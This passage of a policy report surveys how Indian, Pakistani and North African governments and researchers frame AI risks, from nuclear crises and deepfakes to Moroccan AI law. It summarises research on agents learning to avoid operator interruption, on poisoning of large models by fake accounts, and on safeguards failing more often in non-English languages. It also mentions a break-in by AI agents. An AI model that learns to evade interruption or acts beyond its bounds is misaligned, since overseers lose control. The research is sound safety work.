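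Cyber operations are the one route by which the newest AI models could make a large difference to these dangers. Sahar Khan pointed out in March 2026 that AI speeds up the search for software weaknesses, and that an attack on networks close to nuclear command could frighten a government into acting quickly, even if the attacker had no nuclear target in mind. When Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in four months later, it did not know whose agents were responsible. The scenario is hypothetical, but if something similar happened to a military network in a crisis, India and Pakistan would suspect each other first.

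Saima Sial, writing for the Centre for International Strategic Studies (CISS) in Islamabad, imagines a cyberattack on AI-driven missile command that sets off false alarms and then an unintended nuclear exchange. The scenario assumes that missile command relies on AI, but there is little public evidence on whether it does. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, relied on technical, media and industry reports to compare AI in the nuclear forces of China, India and the United States because the governments had made so little clear.

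### The conflict of May 2025

The four-day conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is the closest thing to a test of these ideas. Both sides used many drones. Indian officials later credited Akashteer, an automated air-defence network, with stopping Pakistani drones and missiles, but this is India's claim about its own equipment.

According to South Asian Voices (2026), an online magazine on the region's security, India reportedly struck air and missile bases that analysts suspected of housing or supporting Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, then called for a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees the arsenal. These events were the most alarming part of the conflict, and they did not require AI.

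The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting could hit nuclear infrastructure, and adds that India "launched such an attack" in 2025. That claim is easy to misread, because other reports are consistent with strikes on the bases but do not establish that AI chose the targets or that the weapons were autonomous.

The evidence on deepfakes is mixed. Modern Diplomacy's *How AI-Powered Disinformation Could Ignite a Nuclear Crisis in South Asia* (2025) describes AI-made satellite images, fake videos of explosions, and an audio message in which a senior Pakistani commander declares a nuclear alert. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* repeats the audio claim in very similar words, so it probably does not independently confirm it. Before treating the recording as fact, a reader would want a copy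 of it, the account that first posted it, and some sign that an official took it seriously.

Fact-checkers identified a different deepfake at the time, a video in which Pakistan's military spokesman seemed to admit losing two jets. The idea that a deepfake nearly caused a nuclear exchange is conjecture, and the fighting stopped on 10 May, the day the nuclear recording supposedly spread.

### The institutes in Lahore, Islamabad and Delhi

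Two prominent Pakistani institutes in this field are the Centre for Security, Strategy and Policy Research (CSSPR) at the University of Lahore and Strategic Foresight for Asia (StrafAsia) in Islamabad. Rabia Akhtar directs CSSPR. Adil Sultan, a co-founder of StrafAsia, spent more than 14 years at the Strategic Plans Division, the military body that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

A month before the conflict, the two published proposals with two Indians, Ruhee Neog and Hina Pandey, in BASIC's *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies in South Asia* (2025). BASIC is a London think tank, and the British government paid for the project. Neog directs the Institute of Peace and Conflict Studies in India. Pandey has worked for the Centre for Air Power Studies in New Delhi and advised the foreign ministry's disarmament division. People with these careers know how nuclear forces work, but they are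 unlikely to question whether their country should have them.

BASIC surveyed Indian, Pakistani and outside experts and then held private meetings in Bahrain and Istanbul. Pakistani respondents rated almost every new military technology as much worse for crisis management than Indian respondents did. Indians were less critical of missile defence and hypersonic weapons, where India is ahead. BASIC thinks this reflects a bias in which each side sees its own weapons as defensive and assumes that the other side knows this. In Bahrain, one participant said their country's quantum computing would only protect it from cyberattacks. A participant from the other country replied that it would also make attacking easier.

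Bias probably explains some of the gap, but Pakistanis who worry more than Indians about Indian missile defence may be right that it threatens them more.

Pakistani commentary often has the same slant. In an opinion piece written with another analyst, Yasir Hussain fears that AI could tempt India's leaders into a more aggressive doctrine, but he proposes measures that would bind both countries, such as better communication channels and agreements on responsible military use. Mirza and Mujahid (2025), in the journal of the Islamabad Policy Research Institute, also want confidence-building measures to prevent an arms race. According to a paper for an event at Harvard's Belfer Center, reassurance may nonetheless get harder as AI shows each side more of what the other's forces are doing, because suspicion grows and even restraint starts to look like preparation.

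Indian defence institutes have published less on AI in particular. In *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, the Indian nuclear strategist Manpreet Sethi identifies four ways military AI could destabilise deterrence. Sethi argues that AI is entering nuclear command systems even though nearly everyone agrees that a human must stay in control. This is compatible with Sahar Khan's statement that AI does not run launch systems, because AI might filter the information while a person makes the decision. The weak point would then be the person's trust in the filter.

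Indian and Pakistani researchers writing for BASIC propose modest remedies. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and the researchers suggest extending that agreement to cover cyberattacks on nuclear command. They also suggest that each country promise to keep humans in control of decisions in AI-enabled warfare. Some participants in Istanbul thought such promises were politically impossible unless the five older nuclear powers made them first.

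Sahar Khan proposes adding a hotline for drone incidents and a "pause-and-verify" rule, which would require a second confirmation before automated air defences expand their list of targets during an unclear alert. A pause that prevents a mistaken shot can also let a real drone through. It is probably worth the risk when the drone is likely to do less damage than the war that a mistaken shot could start.

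### The nuclear fail-safe workshop

On 20 and 21 May 2026, CSSPR and StrafAsia held an online workshop with the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, and the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, a security group based in Seoul. Senior Pakistani and American experts and officials discussed fail-safe reviews, in which a government checks its own safeguards against the accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The United States has done two, in 1990–92 and 2022–24.

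NTI's summary, *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–Pakistan Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue*, lists AI with cyber capabilities, hypersonic weapons and attacks on satellites as developments that may leave leaders less time in a crisis. Participants wanted to protect the time available to verify a warning. They also said reviewers should examine misinformation, misinterpretation and the way people work with machines, as well as technical faults, and consider how these might combine. For example, a false video that might be harmless by itself could persuade an officer to believe a faulty sensor.

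According to the summary, the second American review covered AI, but the technology has changed so much since 2024 that the analysis may be out of date. Participants suggested updating one part of a review at a time, so that a government could re-examine AI without repeating the whole review.

Pakistan has its own oversight, including a system that combines information for a rapid response to an incident. But according to the summary, only a few people see the risks across the country's whole nuclear force from day to day. This matters because AI could be introduced separately into surveillance, communications and air defence, with nobody responsible for the combined effect.

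Pakistan could conduct a fail-safe review without a treaty or India's consent, which makes a review much easier to start than anything BASIC proposed. The findings can stay secret, so outsiders may never learn whether the review led to any fixes. NTI does not report that Pakistan agreed to conduct one.

### How India and Pakistan vote on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. Pakistan wants a binding treaty on them, while India resists a ban and prefers non-binding norms within the existing laws of war. These positions suit each country's interests, since a treaty would restrain India, the richer country, more than Pakistan. However, Pakistan is also buying and building armed drones.

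Since 2023, the General Assembly has voted every year on a resolution about lethal autonomous weapons. The totals below come from the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) and the UN records of the same title for 2024 and 2025.

| Assembly vote | For–against–abstaining | India | Pakistan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 December 2023 | 152–4–11 | Against | Neither against nor abstaining |
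| 2 December 2024 | 166–3–15 | Abstained | For |
| 1 December 2025 | 164–6–7 | Neither against nor abstaining; for in committee | Neither against nor abstaining |

Human Rights Watch (2024) lists India's 2023 vote. Pakistan is not listed among that year's opponents or abstainers, so it either voted in favour or was one of the 26 countries that missed the vote. In 2024, India was the only one of the nine South Asian and North African countries discussed here that did not vote in favour.

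India's position seems to have changed a great deal in two years, but the text had also moved closer to what India wanted. In its statement after the November 2025 committee vote, India (2025) thanked the sponsors for accommodating its concerns. It still wanted the talks to stay in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the Geneva forum where states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a result. In the committee's 2026 vote, 163 states were in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, but that total does not show how India or Pakistan voted.

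The Geneva talks have moved slowly. In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). In November, a review conference failed to authorise treaty negotiations and gave experts two more years to draft an instrument, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). States will then decide whether the instrument will be binding. The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) lists the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules. Objections from other states allowed India to stay quiet.

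In December 2025 the United Nations General Assembly demanded that states keep human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. RSIS, a Singapore institute, reports that India and Pakistan both abstained, and no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. Pakistan abstained even though it insists on human control over autonomous weapons.

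The abstentions do not mean that either country wants a machine to make the decision. *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (Ballawar, 2026) finds the same conviction about human judgement in India's 2026 statement to the Conference on Disarmament as in the resolution India had declined to support. Nuclear states may dislike having the Assembly tell them how to run their arsenals. A joint promise by India and Pakistan would avoid that problem, but it looks unlikely. In November 2026, a UN committee passed a Pakistani-backed draft on regional control of conventional arms by 180 votes to 2, with India and Israel opposed (The New Indian Express, *India, Israel vote against UN draft on regional arms control*, 2026).

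### Is superintelligence like the bomb?

Some Pakistanis draw a different lesson from their nuclear history. *AI is the new power*, a 2025 opinion piece in The News, compares the AI race with Smiling Buddha, India's first nuclear test in 1974, which spurred Pakistan to build its own bomb. It argues that a country without advanced AI is exposed to cyberwar, economic exclusion and pressure from countries that have it. It describes Pakistan's place in the race as "Nowhere", and calls for a task force under the prime minister and national data centres under the Strategic Plans Division.

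The writer is a former senator who once chaired the Higher Education Commission. This description fits Javaid Laghari, whose 2026 Geo News article also urged Pakistan to develop AI despite the danger. The two pieces are therefore probably one person's view rather than evidence of a wider movement.

The same article warns that superintelligence would by its nature be uncontrollable, and that an American attempt to monopolise it could provoke China, set off pre-emptive strikes and, at worst, end the human race. This warning is hard to reconcile with the article's advice to catch up. A nuclear weapon deters because its owner controls it. If nobody can control a superintelligence, a Pakistani one would add to the danger without protecting Pakistan.

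The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons works better for less powerful AI systems. A country whose rival has a better model for finding software flaws is exposed, and would gain from having one itself. But Pakistan could build a bomb with enough determination, whereas its main AI data centre is far too small for it to compete at the frontier. Muhammad Ali Baig, a researcher at CISS, also uses the nuclear comparison, but to argue for regulation. The Lowy Institute's *Muhammad Ali Baig* page lists an article by him on AI's "Oppenheimer moment" and another on deepfakes and nuclear weapons.

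The proposal to put data centres under the Strategic Plans Division, which manages Pakistan's warheads, carries a danger that the article does not mention. In a crisis, Indian planners might not be able to tell whether these large, visible buildings served universities or nuclear command. Pakistan might read an attack on them as the start of an attack on its arsenal.

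## How do Morocco, Egypt, Tunisia and Algeria frame the risks?

Morocco's government worries mainly about misuse of people's data and images, cyberattacks, and dependence on foreign technology. Algerian legislators have concentrated on cybercrime. There is little evidence on Egypt and even less on Tunisia. Loss of control hardly comes up in any of the four countries, although a Moroccan minister asked in Geneva who should be held responsible when a network of AI agents causes harm. She spoke nine days before Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in.

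### A research centre near Rabat

That minister, Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, used to run AI Movement, Morocco's best-known AI research centre. It belongs to Mohammed VI Polytechnic University (UM6P) and is on its Salé campus, near Rabat. The fertiliser company OCP and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) founded the centre in 2021, according to Barlaman Today, a Moroccan news site relaying an early 2024 report in Le Monde. OCP paid it about €1 million a year. Research contracts and training courses had raised the budget to €3.5 million by 2023, while MIT had put more than a billion dollars into its own AI school.

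The centre had seven teaching researchers and eighteen doctoral students. One of its main projects was a phone app that scans a document in French or English and reads it aloud in Darija, Moroccan Arabic, so a woman who cannot read can understand a prescription without showing it to a neighbour. Other students worked on drone swarms that use less energy and make decisions without a central controller. None of the projects in the report is about testing a powerful model or keeping one under control. A centre of that size could do useful safety research on models that anyone can download, but it could hardly run a testing programme like that of Britain's institute.

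In November 2023, UNESCO's member states approved AI Movement as a "Category 2" centre, meaning it works under UNESCO's auspices without being part of the organisation. Zouiten (2024) reports in *UM6P to Host High-Level Forum on Artificial Intelligence, Development in Africa* that Seghrouchni called this a "label of excellence" and said the centre would develop trustworthy, ethical and responsible AI to solve social problems. The status is a judgement about the centre's aims and standing, but it does not make the centre an AI safety institute, and UNESCO does not check models there.

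Seghrouchni's field is closer to the problems of 2026 than the centre's projects are. According to UN Global Compact's *Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni*, she taught at Sorbonne University in Paris and specialises in multi-agent systems, the study of how separate programs cooperate, compete and interfere with each other. She was elected general chair of the field's main international conference for 2020. She joined the Moroccan government in October 2024 as minister delegate for digital transition.

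### Who answers for a network of agents?

She used that expertise in Geneva on 7 July 2026, at the first UN dialogue on AI governance. According to Maroc.ma (2026), the Moroccan government's portal, she argued that in an agentic system, where several autonomous agents each do part of a task, no single person is directly behind the final decision. If the result is harmful, it may be impossible to establish where and when the mistake happened, or how much each agent contributed. Long chains of cause and effect and models with billions of parameters make this harder. She called liability for such systems probably one of the biggest legal challenges of the decade.

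Her example was Morocco's own administration, which handles about 52 million transactions a year. When a family applies for a benefit, one agent might read the application, a second check it against a register, a third calculate the amount and a fourth send the refusal. If agents handled every transaction this way and got one in a thousand wrong, about 52,000 people a year would have a complaint, and any of the four agents could have made the error.

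The legal part of this problem may be easier than Seghrouchni suggests. A legislature could make the administration liable for the outcome whichever agent caused it, much as an employer often has to pay for an employee's mistake. The family would then get its money without anyone tracing the fault. Tracing would still matter to engineers repairing the system and to a ministry seeking its money back from a supplier.

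All the agents in the July break-in belonged to OpenAI, so nobody had to divide the blame among several owners, but Hugging Face could not at first tell whose they were. Amlan Mohanty has proposed standards in India for identifying which agent did what, which would help with that problem and would also help Morocco's ministries.

Her account is still the most precise threat model from any of these four governments. Like Mohanty's, it does not depend on any agent having a goal of its own. *Morocco Advances AI and Digital Partnerships in Geneva* (Manlaykhaaf, 2026) lists human oversight and risk prevention throughout a system's life among the panel's subjects, along with the protection of children and women. It does not mention how a person would stop a network of agents that was already doing damage.

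Three months later Seghrouchni was out of office. Morocco held elections in September, and on 16 October the king appointed a new government with Ahmed Rahhou as minister of artificial intelligence, digital transformation and administrative reform (Al Mouahidi, 2026, *King Mohammed VI Chairs Appointment Ceremony of New Moroccan Cabinet*). The minister's title had not included artificial intelligence before. Rahhou, a former banker who had headed the country's competition authority, thinks about the risks quite differently from Seghrouchni.

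### Morocco's many drafts

Morocco has been preparing AI legislation for two years. Bill 396, on the use of AI, reached the lower house on 31 December 2024 and included cybersecurity rules, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Morocco*. In 2025 Seghrouchni presented a broader text called Digital X.0. It was a draft that the government's legal office was still reviewing, although the headline of CADE's *Morocco introduces Digital X.0 law to drive AI governance and digital sovereignty* calls it a law. The draft covered AI, digital identity and data exchange between public bodies, and the government had not yet sent it to parliament in November 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Morocco prepares new legislation to accelerate digital transformation*.

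In June 2026 the ministry was preparing a bill on digital administration with provisions on AI (Ahdath.info, 14 June), and the legislator Hanaa Belkheir proposed a national AI agency. *Proposition de loi pour créer une Agence nationale de l’IA* (Chaker, 2026) quotes her conviction that Morocco can be among the countries that shape the new technology, an argument more about opportunity than danger. In July, Seghrouchni revealed that a bill on digital resilience was struggling to get through. Le360's *Souveraineté numérique* reports this alongside a warning that AI is speeding up cyberattacks, one of the dangers the government took most seriously but was slowest to address.

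The national strategy has moved faster, at least on paper. Morocco launched its AI roadmap, Morocco AI 2030, on 12 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. By 2030, the government wants to add 100 billion dirhams (about $10 billion) to the economy through AI, create 50,000 jobs and train 200,000 graduates, iAfrica reports. Seghrouchni presented AI as a pillar of national sovereignty. A network of "Jazari" institutes is to carry out much of the roadmap. Rahhou announced the launch of the same roadmap to parliament again in November.

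### The law Rahhou has in mind

Rahhou described his plans to Hespress, a Moroccan news site, on 17 November. The title of Hespress's *المغرب يخطط لتقنين الذكاء الاصطناعي دون التزامات على الشركات العالمية* (2026) means "Morocco plans to regulate AI without obligations on global companies", and that is an accurate summary. The law would govern how people in Morocco use AI. It would forbid some uses, require prior authorisation, a declaration or tracking for others, and leave the rest free. His main examples are taking a person's voice or picture and exploiting it without consent, and feeding health data into an AI system at will. He also mentioned social scoring, in which a state gives citizens points for good behaviour and punishes those who lose too many, and said Morocco would probably not adopt it. ("Probably" is an odd word to choose there.)

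Rahhou regards OpenAI and similar companies as only service providers. He said they could train their systems to withhold data from anyone without authorisation, but Moroccan law would not require it. The law is still under discussion.

Rahhou told Hespress that every country with an AI law, including the members of the European Union, has taken this approach. He is wrong about the EU. Its AI Act does ban and restrict particular uses, as he favors, but it also puts duties on the companies that make general-purpose models and requires the makers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce systemic risks.

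He left out the half that bears on advanced AI. His threat model assumes that a person misuses a tool to harm another person in Morocco, and that a court can punish the offender. This fits a faked intimate video very well, but not an agent that breaks into a Moroccan bank from a test environment in California, because there is no user to punish. The committee behind India's 2025 guidelines took a similar approach, though by October 2026 India's minister was at least asking the leading AI countries for common principles of evaluation.

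Rahhou may be showing restraint because Morocco is a small market, and a company facing expensive obligations there could stop offering its service. But the state has some bargaining power as a customer, since a government with 52 million transactions a year has contracts to offer. It could put safety requirements into those contracts, as Urvashi Aneja proposes for India, without needing a law that binds OpenAI.

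A week earlier, Rahhou had told a parliamentary committee that banning AI tools would be the most dangerous option because people would keep using them without guidance, Hespress reported. He compared this to the informal economy. The argument against banning chatbots is convincing, but few people in Morocco or elsewhere are proposing a ban, and the argument doesn't address whether the state should demand safety tests from suppliers.

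### Dependence, water and electricity

Morocco's government gives a different list of dangers in its budget plans for 2027. According to allAfrica's *Maroc* (2026), an article from the Casablanca newspaper Libération, the risks are the digital divide, cyberthreats, technological dependence, and AI's use of energy and water. The conclusion is that Morocco must strengthen its digital sovereignty and train its people. The list does not include faked images and stolen voices, which Rahhou put first three weeks later.

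The two lists probably differ because they come from different ministries. A finance ministry thinks about what a country pays and whom it depends on, while Rahhou was explaining a law about conduct. Still, the government has a problem if it believes both, because it says dependence on foreign suppliers is dangerous but has ruled out placing any legal requirements on them.

Morocco is responding by building more at home. According to Hespress, the state has processed every issue of the official gazette since 1913, about 400,000 pages, and its teams are preparing 10,000 hours of recorded Darija. They have also collected around 300 million units of Moroccan text. If these units are tokens, the word fragments in which AI developers measure text, the collection is tiny by industry standards. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, 50,000 times as many. The Moroccan material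 could be very useful for adapting an existing model to Moroccan law and speech, but Morocco would still depend on a model built by someone else, as would the small Pakistani models that Fahad Umer proposes.

Water deserves more attention than it gets in most writing on AI risk. Morocco is dry and wants to build large data centres, which can strain its water supply even if the AI works perfectly. The government can reduce this harm without the cooperation of any AI company by deciding where the centres go and how they are cooled.

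### The speeches in Fez

People outside the ministries used stronger language at a conference at the Euromed University of Fez on 27 and 28 April 2026. The university's president, Mostapha Bousmina, said the world was witnessing "a clash between human civilization and artificial intelligence" (Ou-ouda, 2026, *Fez Euromed University Hosts High-Level AI Forum on Future of Human Civilization*). He then named more familiar dangers, from job losses to cyberwarfare. André Azoulay, an adviser to the king, objected to machines thinking in place of people.

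APA News, an African news agency, reported 2,100 participants from 74 countries and listed their concerns as employment, personal data, disinformation that could destabilise societies, military AI, cybersecurity, and data centres' electricity use. Bousmina wanted rules that protect personal data without holding back innovation, and he praised what the Moroccan authorities were already doing.

Ou-ouda puts part of the Fez conference under the heading "existential risk", but the speakers he quotes there talked about values and who governs the technology. None of them described a way AI could end humanity. Conference speeches are weak evidence of anyone's priorities, since speakers at such events like large themes and don't have to choose between priorities. The conference does show that senior people in Morocco find it natural to talk about AI as a threat to civilisation, while the government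 is drafting rules about photographs.

Morocco also has at least one AI policy specialist. Abdessalam Jaldi works on AI and international law at the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan think tank, and teaches digital law at UM6P, according to his Chatham House biography. The biography describes his field but not his opinions, so it doesn't show which risks he or the think tank would put first.

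### Buying autonomous defences

The Moroccan armed forces are acquiring the kind of technology that worried several speakers in Fez. In June 2026 they agreed with Harmattan AI, a French defence company, to develop, produce and deploy autonomous defence systems, including some that stop drones. The agreement provides for a factory, research centres and work with universities in Morocco.

*Morocco Partners with Harmattan AI to Develop Autonomous Defense Systems*, an entry in the OECD's online monitor of AI incidents, classes the agreement as a hazard because autonomous weapons could injure people or destabilise a region. The summary is machine-written and does not represent the official view of the OECD or Morocco. No Moroccan official names a risk in the entry.

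Morocco, Egypt, Tunisia and Algeria all voted in 2024 for the General Assembly's resolution on lethal autonomous weapons. Morocco's vote is compatible with the purchase, particularly if most of the systems shoot at drones and not at people. But software that finds and tracks a drone without human help can be adapted to find other targets, and a Moroccan factory would give the armed forces more freedom to adapt it. Algeria broke off relations with Morocco in 2021, and its generals will presumably plan for what the systems could become. The pressures that Sahar Khan describes between India and Pakistan could also arise between Morocco and Algeria, on a smaller scale and without nuclear weapons.

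### Two Moroccans on the limits of safety

The most relevant technical work by Moroccans comes from abroad. Rachid Guerraoui, a professor at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, Switzerland, specialises in computer systems that keep working when some of their parts fail or send false information. El Mahdi El Mhamdi worked with him there and later joined the École Polytechnique near Paris. Their research relies on European funding and colleagues, so it is evidence of what Moroccan researchers abroad work on rather than of a Moroccan view.

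In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and two colleagues asked how to stop agents that learn from experience without teaching them to avoid being stopped. An agent of this type keeps a score Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s, which estimates the total reward that will follow. After every step it corrects the score:

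Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the new situation, α sets how fast the agent learns, and γ sets how much it values later rewards. The last term uses the best action a′ available in the new situation. Suppose an operator sometimes interrupts the agent to prevent an accident. If interruptions lower the agent's score for a place, the agent will learn to avoid that place, and the operator will have trained it to escape supervision. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had shown in 2016 that a single agent using this formula avoids the problem, because the formula uses the best next action rather than the one the operator forces.

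The protection can fail when there are several agents. For example, two robots might share a narrow doorway in a warehouse. The operator often halts the second robot near the door, so the first gets through quickly and collects more reward. If the first robot observes only its own actions, it will learn that the doorway is a good place to be, not that the operator keeps clearing the way. Its behavior then depends on the interruptions, even though the operator has never interrupted it.

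El Mhamdi and colleagues define the goal with two conditions. The agents must continue to try every action in every situation, however frequent the interruptions become. And once the current scores, situation and actions are given, the chance of an interruption, θ, must make no difference to how the scores change:

P(Qₜ₊₁ | Qₜ, sₜ, aₜ, θ) = P(Qₜ₊₁ | Qₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

They prove that agents which observe everyone's actions can meet these conditions with a suitable learning rule, because the first robot can then observe that the second one stood still. Agents that observe only their own actions do not meet the conditions in general, but they can if they detect interruptions and discard what they observed during interrupted steps.

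This is substantive research on loss of control, done nine years before the July break-in, but it would not have prevented that episode. The proofs are about simple learners with a known formula, whereas OpenAI's agents were language models that could reason about their situation in words. Resistance to interruption was also not the main problem in July. The paper's lasting contribution is the doorway problem, which shows that testing whether one agent accepts being stopped is not enough to predict what a thousand agents will learn from watching each other being stopped.

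The second paper, *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022), is more pessimistic. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues argue that nobody can build a large model that is both as accurate as developers want and provably secure. High accuracy seems to require the model to memorise much of its training data. Most of that data comes from internet users, who differ enormously from one another. Some of it is private, and some comes from fake accounts run to manipulate the model.

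Each of these facts creates a mathematical limit. To guarantee privacy, a developer has to add enough random noise during training that no one person's data can noticeably change the result. The necessary noise generally grows with the number of parameters, so a large model loses more accuracy for the same guarantee. Fake accounts create another limit. An algorithm can filter them out by discarding outliers if honest users resemble each other, but when honest users vary widely, a careful attacker can look like an unusual honest minority, and no algorithm can remove the attacker without also removing real minorities. Such a filter might discard speakers of Darija, for example, because their writing makes up a very small part of the text on the internet.

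Results of this sort are lower bounds, so they hold for every possible algorithm under the stated assumptions. Their relevance depends on whether those assumptions describe real models. A developer can avoid the assumptions by choosing the training data more carefully, or by accepting a weaker guarantee that stops most attackers but not all. Companies do both, and the models have become much more capable since 2022. The argument is still a reason to be wary of absolute promises. If a supplier trains a model on patients' data and tells a Moroccan hospital that the model cannot leak it, the supplier is claiming more than the mathematics allows, unless it has given up some accuracy.

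"Safety" in this paper means privacy and resistance to manipulation. The term does not cover a model that pursues its own goal, so the impossibility claimed in the title does not establish whether alignment is possible.

### Egypt

The Egyptian government adopted a charter for responsible AI in 2023 and published the second edition of its national AI strategy in January 2025. Under the charter, humans should keep the final decision and be able to modify, stop or retire a system, which is a basic safeguard against losing control. But its principles cover ordinary uses of AI, and it dates from before companies deployed agents widely. The government does not explain in the charter how people might find themselves unable to stop a system.

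One Egyptian, the industrialist and politician Mohamed Abou El Enein, did connect the two subjects in Fez. He asked whether AI would "align with our values, or distance us from our humanity", according to Ou-ouda. He doubted humanity was ready to manage the power it was creating, and warned of risks ranging from misinformation to autonomous warfare. He used the vocabulary of alignment research to ask a broader moral question. This is common outside the field, and it can lead people who mean different things to think they agree.

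Nagla Rizk, an economist at the American University in Cairo, focuses on the labour market and the people whom growth has left behind. In *Artificial Intelligence and Inequality in the Middle East* (2020), she argued that AI could deepen the region's existing inequalities. She wrote this before ChatGPT was released, and more capable models have since made her concern about jobs more pressing. She does not speak for the Egyptian government.

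### Tunisia

Chinasa Okolo lists Tunisia among the African countries with an AI strategy, but little else can be said with confidence about the government's position. Inclusion on the list does not show which risks the strategy covers or whether anyone has carried it out.

Tunisians who worry about deepfakes have to consider who would decide what counts as fake, a difficulty that also troubles Pakistani journalists. Since 2022, presidential Decree 54 has allowed courts to imprison people for up to five years for spreading false news online. A government with that power does not obviously need another law against AI disinformation, and its critics may reasonably fear one. This is a reason to expect Tunisian civil society to be wary of state regulation, though it is an inference from the decree, not a finding about what Tunisian groups have said about advanced AI.

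### Algeria

Algeria's parliament has treated AI mostly as a new tool for criminals. According to the Inter-Parliamentary Union, Algeria strengthened its cybercrime law in April 2024. In June 2025 a committee of the lower house held a seminar on AI and cybercrime, where participants wanted tougher penalties and rules in line with international standards.

Algeria's government was also preparing a bill on ethics and security at every stage of AI research, development and use. As described, the bill would reach further than Morocco's, since it would cover people who build AI as well as those who use it. It would bind developers in Algeria, but the companies with frontier models are elsewhere. The IPU expected the bill to reach parliament soon but gave no date.

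Tougher penalties would deter some fraudsters, but they would do less about a skilled attacker in another country and nothing about an AI agent that acts without a criminal directing it. Although the seminar's focus is natural for a legal affairs committee, it doesn't show the full range of Algerian thinking, because this evidence includes no independent Algerian researchers.

### How far does an African agenda cover North Africa?

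Morocco, Egypt, Tunisia and Algeria all belong to the African Union, and the fullest statement of an African position on AI safety is the white paper *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025). It sorts the risks into the same three classes as the *International AI Safety Report* and illustrates them with African cases, such as election disinformation in Kenya, mobile money fraud in Ghana, and hate speech during the war in Tigray.

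North Africa is nearly absent from the paper, and none of its 25 authors gives an affiliation in the region. Morocco appears because its National Human Rights Council published a report on AI and digital citizenship and called for "human rights by design", meaning that developers should build protections for people's rights into a system from the start. Egypt appears for its policy on electronic waste. The region as a whole comes up once, in a claim that Meta's moderation software wrongly flagged posts in the Middle East and North Africa 77% of the time in 2020. That figure must be a share of the posts the software flagged, because a social network could not keep operating if it deleted three-quarters of all posts.

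Some of the paper's arguments would need changing to fit North Africa. Segun and colleagues describe a continent with almost no computing power, but Morocco alone may have about a third of Africa's data centre capacity. They worry about chatbots replacing call centres in English-speaking countries. Moroccan and Tunisian call centres mostly serve customers in France, but the same chatbots could replace them too. On water, the paper names South Africa, Kenya, Ethiopia and Somalia, but no North African countries. Its concerns about surveillance, foreign influence and dependence apply to the region much more easily.

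Segun and colleagues discuss "loss of control" and military abuse under one heading. The section covers armed groups that might capture AI-enabled weapons, mercenaries who use AI without oversight, and terrorists who make propaganda with open models. In these cases control passes from one group of people to another, whereas an alignment researcher would expect "loss of control" to mean a system that no group of people controls. The paper separates immediate risks from remote and "potentially catastrophic" ones at the outset, and nearly all of it is about the immediate ones.

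Segun and colleagues also use an international index to count how many governments are acting. It covers 41 African countries and records evidence of work on the safety, accuracy and reliability of AI in 11 of them (26.8%). The data end in November 2023, before Egypt's second strategy and Morocco's roadmap, and a country could qualify without having considered frontier models. The figure is best treated as a rough measure of how recently governments took up the subject.

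Their plan has five parts:

- policy based on human rights;
- an African AI Safety Institute, which would test local models and seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier ones;
- public education about AI;
- a warning system for deepfakes and disinformation, with tests in more than 25 African languages;
- a yearly forum at the African Union.

Much of this builds on the African Union's 2024 AI strategy. One of its 15 areas of action is technical standards for safety and security, and it calls for government rules that address "advanced and complex AI Systems". It also calls for an annual safety conference and an expert group on AI, peace and security. The Union has since appointed the experts, but the rest depends on member states because the strategy is not binding. Segun and colleagues think it includes too little on technical safeguards.

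North African governments can also take these questions elsewhere. Seghrouchni promoted a digital development platform in Rabat that Morocco describes as both Arab and African, and Morocco's ambassador to the United Nations has complained that 118 countries are missing from the forums where others write the rules, iAfrica reports. But the proposed African forum would suit Morocco particularly well in one way, because Segun and colleagues want it to negotiate with global technology companies on behalf of all 55 members, for fair terms and better security. Rahhou has decided that Morocco will not impose duties on those companies by itself, but he has not said whether it would do so with other countries.

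## Do AI safeguards fail more often in the languages of these regions?

Some models' safeguards fail more often in these regions' languages than in English, mainly those of small and older models. In other models, the gap is a few percentage points or too small for a test to detect, and some models fail more often in English. Grading mistakes produced part of the gap in at least one earlier study.

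People in both regions often say that safety tested in English does not carry over to other languages. According to Digital Watch, Abhishek Singh said when the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI launched in February that developers test most models mainly in English, although India has 22 official languages. In *SalamahBench*, Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) warn that a model can look safe in English and still be vulnerable in Arabic. Abdelnasser works for a company in Cairo, but many of the others who have tested the claim work in the United States, Britain, Qatar or Singapore.

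### Why safeguards might weaken outside English

Developers train AI models to refuse harmful requests, and they may also add a separate filter that blocks harmful requests or answers. Either safeguard could work less well in Urdu than in English.

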